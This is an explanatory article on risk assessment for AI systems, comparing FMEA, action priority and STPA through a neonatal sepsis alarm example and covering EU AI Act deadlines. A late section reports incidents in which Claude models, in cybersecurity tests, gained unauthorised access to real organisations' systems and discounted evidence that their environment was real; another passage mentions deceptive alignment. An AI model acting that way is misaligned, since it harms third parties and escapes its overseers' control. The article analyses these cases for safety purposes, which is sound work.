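# Finding Weak Points in AI Systems: Risk Assessment, Data Quality and Human Override

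## What counts as a weak point in an AI system

A weak point in an AI system is a part, data source, interaction or human task where a plausible fault can lead to harm without enough safeguards to stop it. The system consists of the trained model and its data feeds, software, users and procedures, so a weak point may lie far from the model, such as in a loose sensor or a night shift's habits. Organisations have to look for weak points before they let an AI system influence decisions about people, and then decide what to do about those they cannot remove.

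Safety engineers had organised methods for finding weak points as early as the 1940s, in military technology and later for the Apollo missions. Such methods are now routine in building nuclear power plants and passenger planes. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that AI developers have been slow to adopt this knowledge, and that existing methods mostly examine a data set, a model or a user in isolation. They tried a system-wide method on three real cases. One of these, an early-warning model for sepsis in preterm infants, is simple enough to follow from the sensor to the bedside.

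### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection gets out of control and can make several organs fail. Late-onset sepsis appears more than 72 hours after birth, mostly from infections that infants catch in hospital. Doctors struggle to detect it in time, according to Botman's (2024) master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Developing innovative methods for measuring body temperature in preterm infants*. The early signs, such as worsening breathing or trouble with feeding, also fit other conditions, and a blood culture, the standard test, can take up to two days to confirm an infection. Botman cites estimates that between 11% and 19% of newborns with sepsis die.

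In *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model*, Van den Berg and colleagues (2023) in the Netherlands tried to detect late-onset sepsis some hours sooner in infants born at 32 weeks of pregnancy or earlier. Using hospital records from 2008 until 2019, they compared 292 infants who developed the condition with 1,497 who did not. Their inputs were heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the ward already records, at one value a minute.

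On a ward, the system would work as follows. Software turns the minute-by-minute readings into features, which are numbers that summarise the readings. The model multiplies each feature x by a weight b that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

This is logistic regression. Rismani and colleagues call the algorithm linear regression, but linear regression would stop at the weighted sum. The software repeats the calculation every hour and sends an alarm when p passes a chosen threshold. A clinician then decides whether to order tests and whether to treat. A lower threshold catches more infections but also produces more alarms.

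On past records, the model separated infected from uninfected infants moderately well. Its AUC was 0.73 at the time doctors first suspected sepsis, meaning that a randomly chosen infected infant would score higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also replayed each infant's hospital stay hour by hour with several alarm thresholds. Within a limit of three alarms a day, at least 47% of the infected infants set off an alarm before any doctor suspected sepsis. The team treated three alarms a day as the threshold for alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms dull attention. Because no clinician responded to these simulated alarms, the study measured detection but not whether infants would get treatment sooner.

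Suppose an infant on a ward with this system falls ill at night. The infant's score stays just under the threshold, as it may for up to 53% of infected infants in the hours before a doctor suspects infection. For months alarms have tended to come before symptoms, so the nurse on duty has come to take the lack of an alarm as a good sign, and the blood culture waits until morning. The infant loses several hours of treatment even though the sensors read correctly, the software ran as written, and the model performed at its published level.

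An alarm can do harm, as can a missed infection. A limit of three alarms a day allows about 1,100 a year, while the 292 infected infants over the study period average about 25 a year. A system running at its limit would therefore send mostly false alarms, even if the limit covered the whole ward and each infected infant set off ten alarms. A false alarm can lead to antibiotics that the infant does not need, and Botman links needless antibiotics to longer hospital stays, higher mortality and resistant bacteria. Even a correct alarm can be dangerous. Rismani and colleagues point out that a physician who does not understand the reason for it may order the wrong laboratory test or reach the wrong diagnosis.

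### From failure mode to residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several things that people usually lump together as "something going wrong". The differences are easier to see in a case where a part does break. Suppose the clip measuring oxygen saturation slips off an infant's foot, and the software fills the gap in the readings with the last good value.

A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or step can fail to do its job. The clip can slip off, read too high, or send its data late. Each is a separate failure mode because each has different effects and needs a different remedy.

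A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. With the clip off, the model scores old numbers while the staff believe the infant is being monitored. This does no harm if the infant stays healthy, but if an infection sets in during those hours, the alarm may come late or never. The hazard is the lack of monitoring, and the unfavourable condition is the infection, which the ward has much less control over.

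*Harm* is the injury or other damage that results. Rismani and colleagues use the broader term *loss* for any violation of something a stakeholder values. For the sepsis alarm, they list four losses: death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the credibility of the physician in charge, and a breach of patient privacy. An analyst who looked only for physical injury would miss a data feed that exposes medical records but might never hurt an infant.

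*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Assessing it requires both, because a slipped clip may be common and usually harmless, while a fault that silences every alarm on the ward may be rare and very serious.

A *safeguard* is anything, technical or human, that prevents a fault from causing harm. Examples include a "sensor off" message and a nurse who checks the clip on each round. Safeguards can also introduce faults. In Botman's research data, detached sensors produced false low temperatures, so Botman replaced every body temperature below 35 °C with the previous reading. That may be sensible for a study of past records. But abnormally low temperature is also a sign of sepsis, so the same rule in a live alarm could delete the reading that should trigger it.

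*Residual risk* is the risk left after the safeguards are in place. Here, a large part of it is the infants with sepsis whom the model misses. A ward that installed the alarm would still need doctors and nurses to look for sepsis as carefully as before, and a way to notice if they stopped doing so.

If a clip slips off and triggers a clear message, the failure mode has a reasonable safeguard behind it. The same clip is a weak point if the software silently fills the gap. The quiet night on the ward is also a weak point, although an engineer who inspected every component would have found nothing to repair. Such cases are why Rismani and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, arising from how people, technology and their surroundings interact.

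### How a learned model differs from other parts

Much of this applies to any alarm, including one built from simple fixed rules. A model that learned its behaviour from data adds three difficulties.

One weak point is that nobody can write down in full what the model should do. Testers can check an ordinary component against its written specification. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and this set is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. Engineers can test this assumption on many inputs, but not on all of them.

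Even the examples in the sepsis project are uncertain. The team counted an infant as infected when a blood culture came back positive, but such cultures can be contaminated. Nobody had recorded when the infections actually started, so the team used the time of the positive culture instead. If an alarm sounds nine hours before the culture, no one can tell from the records whether the model caught an early infection or raised a false alarm that happened to precede the culture. This problem has little to do with opacity, because someone who can read every weight in a logistic regression still has no document that gives the right score for a particular infant at a given time.

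The second difficulty is that a model's errors follow from its data. Two copies of a fixed model make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy is no safeguard against the first, unlike a second pump of the same make, which will usually wear out at a different time. The mistakes also cluster. According to the National Academies, learning methods favour common cases and err more often on rare ones, and a model can learn accidental patterns. In their example, a system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

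A sepsis model could also learn a shortcut like the snow. Doctors who suspect an infection order tests and start drugs, which are then recorded. A model with access to these records would score very well on old data by detecting the doctors' suspicion, but would be useless before that suspicion arose. Rismani and colleagues list the choice of such variables as an error that a data team could make, and Van den Berg and colleagues took care to leave them out. A model could also have gained accuracy merely by recognising the more premature infants, because before matching, the infected infants had a median gestational age of 28.1 weeks, against 30.3 for the others. Van den Berg's team therefore matched infected infants with controls of similar gestational age. Neither problem can be seen in the finished formula without knowing how the data came about.

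Performance can also change after release even if nobody changes the model. The usual cause is *drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives or in what those data mean. For example, a ward may buy monitors that average the heart rate differently, or admit more infants of a kind that was rare in the training records. The National Academies note a similar problem when a medical imaging system moves from the university hospital that supplied its training data to a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

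A change in the mix of patients can raise a model's error rate even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient. Suppose that a model errs on 5% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the total, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%. If their share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%. An alarm that works may itself cause drift, because clinicians who act on it will test and treat patients earlier than the clinicians whose decisions shaped the training records.

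These difficulties affect the order of the work, which starts with a search for weak points in the parts and in the connections between them. The next step is to reduce them, starting with the riskiest, by redesigning the system or adding safeguards. These two steps resemble the hazard analysis, risk assessment and mitigation that the National Academies describe for safety-critical systems in general. Data checks come next and have to continue for as long as the system runs. They matter more than in ordinary engineering because the data take the place of the missing specification. Some faults will get past all of these steps, so the people around the system need the time, information and authority to reject an output or stop the system.

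### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans certain practices, imposes transparency rules on some other systems, regulates general-purpose models separately, and reserves its most detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. Article 9 requires risk management for these systems, Article 10 sets rules for their data, and Article 14 requires human oversight.

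An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education or border control. Lawyers often call these systems stand-alone. The second is to form part of a product regulated by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The National Law Review includes medical devices among these products, so a sepsis alarm for sale to hospitals would probably qualify in the second way.

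As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to either group. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because delays in technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

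The same regulation lets the Commission limit particular high-risk duties for products, possibly including a sepsis alarm, whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Under another provision, systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A sepsis alarm that reached hospitals in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changed significantly. However, if its makers intended it for public authorities, they and the authorities using it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

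## Listing failures part by part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system or the steps of a piece of work one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, and ranks the failures so that the worst get attention first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a United States military standard from 1949. In the 1970s Ford brought it to the car industry, which now requires it.

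### From a map to a ranked list

The team first maps the process. For the sepsis alarm, the map would run from the sensor on the infant's foot through the data feed, the features, the hourly score and the alarm to the clinician's decision. It should also cover how the model was produced. Rismani and colleagues name three parties with control over the data at that stage: the team that collected them, the team that processed them and the manager of the hospital's database. The analysts would have to guess how the training records came about if they had none of these people with them, and what happens on the ward at night if they had no nurse.

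For each step, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, and what effect it would have. The same event can be an effect at one step and a cause at another. For the sensor, a worn strap is the cause, the slipped clip is the failure mode, and old readings in the software are the effect. When the team examines the software, those old readings become the cause.

Each failure then gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10. *Severity* rates the harm that the effect could do. *Occurrence* rates how often the failure is likely to happen. *Detectability* rates how likely it is to go unnoticed, so 10 is the worst score despite the name. The product of the three is the risk priority number, or RPN:

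RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Without written definitions of the scores, one person may give a failure a 4 and another may give it a 7. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties the occurrence scale to frequencies, from under 0.01% at the bottom to over 5% at the top. It bases the detectability scale on the probability that a failure goes undetected, from below 0.0001 to above 0.2. In an example with a model that looks for lesions on cancer patients' scans, one failure scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detectability. Multiplying these gives a risk priority number (RPN) of 240.

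Here is a short table of the same kind for the sepsis alarm. All the scores are illustrative.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The clip slips off and the software repeats the last reading | The alarm for this infant comes late or never | 8 | 6 | 6 | 288 |
| Choice of features | The data team includes a variable that staff record only once they suspect an infection | The model does well in tests but warns too late on the ward | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
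| Alarm message | The message leaves out the readings behind the alarm | A nurse loses a few minutes looking them up | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Clinician's response | The physician misunderstands the reason for the alarm | The physician orders the wrong laboratory test | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Data feed | The server fails while the screens go on showing "no alarms" | Early warning stops for every infant on the ward | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

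The team works down the list from the highest RPN, looking for a remedy for each failure and then scoring it again. Suppose a "sensor off" message improves the slipped clip's detectability score from 6 to 2. Its RPN falls from 288 to 8 × 6 × 2 = 96, which moves it from first place to last.

### What multiplying the scores does

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe several consequences in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. The RPN can take only 120 distinct values between 1 and 1,000. None of them is a multiple of 11, and the second highest is 900. Many values can also come from several combinations of scores (24 each for 60, 72 and 120), so failures with the same RPN may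 have little in common.

The sepsis table contains a tie of this kind. The badly chosen variable scores 8, 3 and 8, and the badly designed message scores 3, 8 and 8, so both have an RPN of 192. Yet an infant could lose hours of treatment because of the variable, while the message takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. If the team decides that it has underrated both effects and adds one point of severity to each, the message rises to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the variable only to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. The lesser harm then ranks well ahead, because a point of severity adds 64 to the message's RPN and 24 to the variable's.

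Tying the scores to real frequencies does not solve the problem. Suppose that each extra point of occurrence or detectability doubles the probability. The 2022 occurrence scale would work roughly this way if its steps were even, since its top frequency is 500 times its bottom one and nine doublings make 512. A failure that scores 2 for occurrence and 8 for detectability would then occur undetected just as often as one that scores 5 and 5, because both are eight doublings above the bottom of the scales. But with a severity of 8, their RPNs would be 128 and 200, even though the risk is the same. On such scales a team would have to add the occurrence and detectability scores instead of multiplying them, and a team that has the frequencies would do better to multiply those.

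The car industry has since dropped the RPN. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry's quality centre, describes the replacement, which a joint German and American handbook introduced in 2019. The team looks up each combination of scores in a table, rather than multiplying them, to find an *action priority* of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, occurrence less, and detectability least. According to Barsalou, if the priority is high, the team must improve something or record a strong reason why the present controls are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team need do nothing. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its own FMEA standard.

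Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the difference with two factory defects that both have an RPN of 240. Inspectors catch almost all cases of the first defect, but any that escape can kill a customer. The second nearly always escapes and is at worst a minor annoyance. The new table puts the deadly defect first. The handbook also bases detectability scores on the kind of control in place, and inspection by a person can never score better than 6. That limit would apply to a nurse who checks the clip on each round.

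The look-up matrix that Barsalou prints gives a high priority to the slipped clip and the failed data feed in the sepsis table, and a medium one to the other three failures. The data feed rises from last place into the top group, which seems right for a fault that could silence the system across a whole ward. The "sensor off" message cut the clip's RPN by two thirds, but the clip's action priority stays high because the matrix gives so little credit for detection. This makes sense in a factory, where preventing a defect is better than catching it, but infants on a ward will go on kicking sensors loose, so a clear message may be the best safeguard available. The team would have to justify relying on it in writing.

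The new table also has ties and jumps. The variable and the message, which both scored 192 before, are both rated medium, and one more point of severity makes both high. The table doesn't necessarily reduce the work either. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found that 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, while 3,199 had a high action priority. A team that acted only on high priorities would have less to do, but one that also acted on medium priorities would have about as much as before. The simulation used every score equally often, which no real analysis would do, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

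### Whether teams list the failures that happen

Even a perfect ranking is of little use if the list leaves out the important failures. Hospitals have used FMEA since the early 1990s. Shebl and colleagues checked two of these analyses against records of what had gone wrong. Two teams with members from several professions, from two teaching hospitals in the same English hospital trust, each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009 and found 22 relevant incidents.

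The teams had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of the 22 reported incidents. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions with the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body). In their scores, the teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

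Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and incident reports are a poor record of what happens. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems recorded about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. The true share of failures that the teams foresaw could be higher or lower than 13 in 22. But the incidents date from before the teams did their work in 2009, so the omitted doses were already in the trust's database. The teams relied on their experience, and a search of the reports would have found the omitted doses.

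An omission may be easy to overlook because there is no wrong action to picture. On the sepsis ward, for example, a nurse may take the lack of an alarm as a good sign. If the team's map starts with the alarm going off, it has no row for what people do when the alarm stays silent.

In an earlier study, from 2009, the same researchers had asked whether the two teams agreed with each other. Westgard (2012) gives the figures in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. Harsher scoring could explain part of that gap, but the teams also disagreed about which five failures were the worst. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, with nine in common, so a hospital would have spent its money quite differently depending on which team it followed.

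Pooling the lists would have helped, since together they held about 83 different failures. It would also have doubled the staff time, which is considerable even for one FMEA. Westgard reports that the FMEAs in published hospital analyses took, on average, eight people and eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time each.

Lighter versions exist, and Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, tried one in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital, which includes a neonatal intensive care unit. They shortened the scales, so that the highest possible RPN was 100. Each of the eight analyses took a team of three to six people two to four hours, or roughly 6 to 18 hours of staff time. The teams found 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions. In the neonatal unit, for example, a team decided to replace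 the glass bottles used for pasteurising breast milk, which it expected to help with four of the five failures on its list. Even so, staff lacked the time to carry out seven of the 19 analyses they had proposed.

This is good evidence that busy wards can carry out an FMEA, but weaker evidence that it protects patients. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that studies of the method usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report fewer failures afterwards. Shebl and colleagues value mapping the process together more than the scores, and advise hospitals not to rely on FMEA alone. For the sepsis alarm, that would mean using the five RPNs to start a discussion about priorities rather than to settle them.

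### Software that learns

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) raises a different objection, that FMEA suits hardware such as pumps and valves but not AI. Hardware parts fail at random, and engineers know how often from observing many of them. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause, happen whenever the conditions for them recur, and stop only when someone changes the design. There is therefore no failure rate on which to base an occurrence score. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf adds that FMEA looks for defects in components and leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole, so it should be part of a wider analysis.

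An entry in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. It covers "deceptive alignment", a failure mode in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the extreme score justifies a large investment in further work. That investment may well be justified, but the occurrence rating is an opinion, without data comparable to the service records of a thousand pumps, and putting it into a formula does not make it more reliable.

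One response is to examine how the model is made instead of the model itself. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) do this in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They apply process FMEA, which manufacturers use to ask how each step of production could go wrong, to eleven steps of machine learning. In the first five, developers decide which data to ask for, then gather the data, store them, check them and prepare them for training. In the next three, they train the model, tune it and analyse its performance. In the last three, they deploy the model, validate it and study feedback from its use.

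For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list failures and the practices that may prevent them. For example, poor handling of missing values during preprocessing can bias the model, so they suggest a standard procedure for cleaning data. A sepsis team working through this row would have to decide openly what the software does while a clip is off. It could also question a rule that overwrites low temperatures before that rule was used on a ward.

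Another failure is to validate the model on data that depend on the training data, which makes it look more reliable than it is. This would happen if hourly readings from the same infant were in both sets. The remedy is to collect an independent validation set. A third failure occurs when a model keeps learning after release and picks up something wrong that nobody has tested. Schmitt and colleagues recommend switching such learning off, even though every improvement then needs a new round of testing and deployment.

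Their template also supplies guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", which the team applies to each step. This is a simple way to avoid the gap in the hospital study, because a team that had applied "missing" to "give the drug" would probably have thought of omitted doses.

The process view addresses much of Khlaaf's objection. A careless cleaning rule is a systematic fault, and changing the procedure removes it. Khlaaf also argues that rigorous methods for AI must extend to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to them, and several of the eleven steps cover this. However, the template keeps the RPN and its faults, and nobody has a failure rate for "the team picks the wrong variable" either. Some of the remedies do not fit their failures. For choosing the wrong algorithm, for instance, Schmitt and colleagues suggest automatic tuning, which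 would improve the algorithm's settings but not replace it. They also put deployment before validation, and a hospital would want to reverse that order. A team can follow every step carefully and still produce a model that recognises bears by the snow around them, so someone has to test the finished model as well.

Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration of the method to later work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), extends the pipeline and presents the method as having progressed from a concept to a proven method. Practical use can show that engineers are able to apply the template, but showing that it makes their products safer would require a comparison with similar projects that did not use it.

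Other versions of the table also cover the people who work with the model. The "AI-FMEA" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links each failure mode to its causes, to signals that staff can observe and to controls. The failures it lists include unclear rules about whom to alert and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should count against it. A signal is more useful than a detectability score because staff on the ward can watch for it. For the quiet night, the signal could be the time between an infant's first symptoms and the blood culture, which would grow longer as nurses came to rely on the alarm. But a team will measure this only if someone has asked what happens when every part works and no alarm sounds.

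## Tracing failures in how people, software and data interact

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen while every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers took the cars onto ferries, which moved them with their engines off, and could not drive them ashore. No device had failed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

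An STPA team looks for places where control over the system could be inadequate, rather than listing parts that could break. A *controller* is a person, an organisation or a program that acts on something to achieve a goal. It relies on a picture of the situation, called a process model (or, in people, a mental model), which feedback keeps up to date. When the picture is wrong, a controller can follow its rules correctly and still cause an accident. On the Mars Polar Lander, unfolding the legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

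### From a loss to its causes

The analysis has four steps and works backwards from the harm. The first step is to name the losses, such as the death or injury of an infant, and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise listing seven to ten hazards at most. Each should describe a state of the whole system, because naming a faulty part or a person's mistake this early would narrow the search. Rismani and colleagues list "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient" as a hazard for the sepsis alarm, but by this rule it is already a cause. A better version would be that an infant with early signs of sepsis goes untested. Reversing this hazard gives a safety constraint that the ward must test every such infant within a set number of hours, which doctors would have to specify.

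The second step is to draw who controls what and what feedback they receive. Leveson and Thomas start with a coarse drawing that groups two or three pilots into one "flight crew", so the nurse and physician on duty can count as one clinician here. The clinician's control actions are ordering a blood culture and starting or stopping antibiotics. The feedback is the infant's appearance, the monitor readings, the laboratory results and the alarm. An arrow means only that someone can send a command or information, which may still get lost or which the recipient may ignore.

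Where the alarm goes in the drawing depends on the ward's rules. An alarm is feedback if clinicians may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the system constrains the physician's decisions, as Rismani and colleagues point out, and belongs above the physician in the hierarchy. Deciding which case applies also shows who is responsible for what. In the rest of this example, the alarm is only advice.

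In the third step, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the sepsis ward.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The clinician does not order a blood culture while the infant shows early signs of sepsis |
| Wrongly given | The clinician orders a culture for a healthy infant after a false alarm, and a contaminated sample leads to needless antibiotics |
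| Mistimed | The clinician orders the culture only after starting antibiotics, which can hide the infection |
| Wrong duration | The clinician stops the antibiotics too soon or continues them too long |

The last kind applies only to actions that last for some time, so the example switches from the culture to the antibiotics. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, but a team can still miss unsafe actions because it has to think of the situations in which each action would be dangerous.

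No culture was taken on the quiet night. The entry for this omission describes the infant's real condition ("while the infant shows early signs of sepsis") and leaves out what the clinician believes. Leveson and Thomas require this because a false belief is only one possible cause. They would also keep the entry even if the day shift would probably notice the infection, because STPA is a worst-case analysis, in which other safeguards may fail.

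The fourth step is to find out why the action could occur. Suppose the clinician is competent but wrongly believes that the infant has no infection. The feedback may be wrong, as when the clip slips off and the score stays low, or it may never arrive, as when the server fails while the screens still show "no alarms". Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback is missing, and "no alarms" is such a default. The FMEA table for the sepsis alarm already listed both faults.

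That table had no row for a clinician who misreads correct feedback, as on the quiet night. The alarm's silence is only weak evidence against sepsis. Suppose that 20 of every 100 infants with such symptoms have sepsis, and that the alarm would sound for 10% of the others (both numbers are illustrative). If it catches 47% of the sepsis cases, it stays silent for about 11 infants with sepsis and 72 without it. The probability of sepsis after silence is then 10.6 / (10.6 + 72), or about 13%. That drop from 20% is little reason to wait until morning.

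The clinician may also never get the feedback that would correct this belief. If nobody tells the ward which infections the alarm missed, staff see only its correct alerts and its false alarms, and even after months of using it they will not know how likely an infection is when the alarm stays silent.

Each of these causes needs its own remedy. The screen should show the time of the last valid reading and should never display "no alarms" when it has no score. A written rule should require staff to order a culture for an infant with symptoms, whether or not the alarm has sounded. Someone should report missed infections to the ward every month. The team then has to look for causes that do not involve a false belief. For example, the ward's procedure might require staff to wait for an alarm, or the clinician might order the culture but the sample might never reach the laboratory.

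A careful FMEA team could also have found all this, but STPA requires the team to ask about the missing action every time. Finding the quiet-night problem therefore doesn't depend on someone happening to think of it.

### What PHASE adapts for AI

Engineers have used STPA mostly for systems such as aircraft and power plants, where people largely agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani and colleagues adapted it into a guideline for AI called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), meant for people without training in system safety. They developed it through case studies of the sepsis alarm, a program that learns by trial and reward to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to draft storyboards for videos.

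Rismani and colleagues kept the four steps but widened the range of losses. For the insulin program, they listed loss of comfort and autonomy as well as injury to the patient. A storyboard is unlikely to injure anyone, but the artists could lose creativity and diversity in their work. Since such losses would not appear in accident records, they recommend looking for them in published lists of harms from AI, in regulations, and in discussions with the communities affected.

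They also extended the analysis to how developers build a system. For the sepsis alarm, they drew separate diagrams for preparing the data, developing the model and using it on the ward. In the data preparation diagram, teams of people are the controllers of the data set. The model was harder to place in the diagrams, because developers choose its structure and training data but do not control what it learns.

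In all three cases, Rismani and colleagues found that feedback between teams could be missing. Developers often inherit a data set that another group collected years earlier and have no way to report problems to that group. The sepsis model learned from records going back to 2008, so a developer puzzled by an odd value could hardly ask the person who entered it. PHASE therefore counts poor communication between teams as a separate kind of unsafe action, along with malfunctions and with bad design decisions or misuse.

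The insulin program shows why it helps to analyze people and software in the same way. It adjusts doses without a human in between, so it has the same role as the clinician on the sepsis ward. An analyst can ask the same questions about both, such as what information about the patient they act on and what happens when that information is out of date.

These case studies are good evidence that the concepts of STPA fit AI systems, but they do not show whether PHASE finds more hazards than other methods, because Rismani and colleagues did not compare it with any. The lead author carried out the analyses, and four graduate students tried out an early draft of the guideline. The sepsis alarm analysis relied on a preliminary meeting with the developer and a published article. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback represents shared decisions poorly. This is a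 limitation on a ward, where a nurse and a physician often reach a judgement by talking it over. They also warn that a badly done analysis can give false assurance.

### Tests that reached real computers

Analysts can use the same approach to examine an incident afterwards. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

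The hazard is that a model carries out a hacking exercise while connected to real systems. There are at least two controllers: the evaluators, who set up and start the test, and the model, which acts on the computers it can reach. The evaluators' unsafe action was to start a test while the environment was connected. They misunderstood the environment, and the fault was hard for them to see because it lay inside a third party's environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They then gave the model the same wrong information in its instructions, so neither controller was a good check on the other.

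The models received some correct feedback, but Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In STPA, this is a separate cause from the misconfiguration, so repairing the connection would not remove it. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests, so safety depended heavily on keeping the environment isolated.

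The evaluators received feedback late. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents by reviewing transcripts of past tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its earlier automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth, which was among them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

An FMEA would probably have correctly listed failed isolation. An STPA team would also have asked what a model might do if isolation failed after someone had told it that nothing was real. The answer suggests checking for outside connections before every run and alerting a person during the test if the model reaches one. This is easier to see in hindsight, and it would not have prevented every such case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given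 it internet access, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its findings may change this account of the causes.

### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the many comparisons of STPA with older methods, STPA found every cause that the others found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They add that it took much less time and money. For details, they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Leveson developed the method. Two studies by other researchers report more modest results.

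*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis, in which they had to write down what the software must do to be safe.

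| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

These percentages do not measure how complete each method is, because they are shares of the requirements that the groups reported, and nobody knows how many requirements all the groups missed. The three shares also add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counted duplicates. If it counted duplicates, three methods that all found every requirement would have scored 33% each.

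The groups reported about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so they reported requirements at a similar hourly rate. This supports the claim that STPA finds more, but contradicts the claim that it takes less time, at least for beginners. The differences in output were statistically significant, but they come from only nine group reports. The number of requirements also doesn't show which ones would prevent a serious accident.

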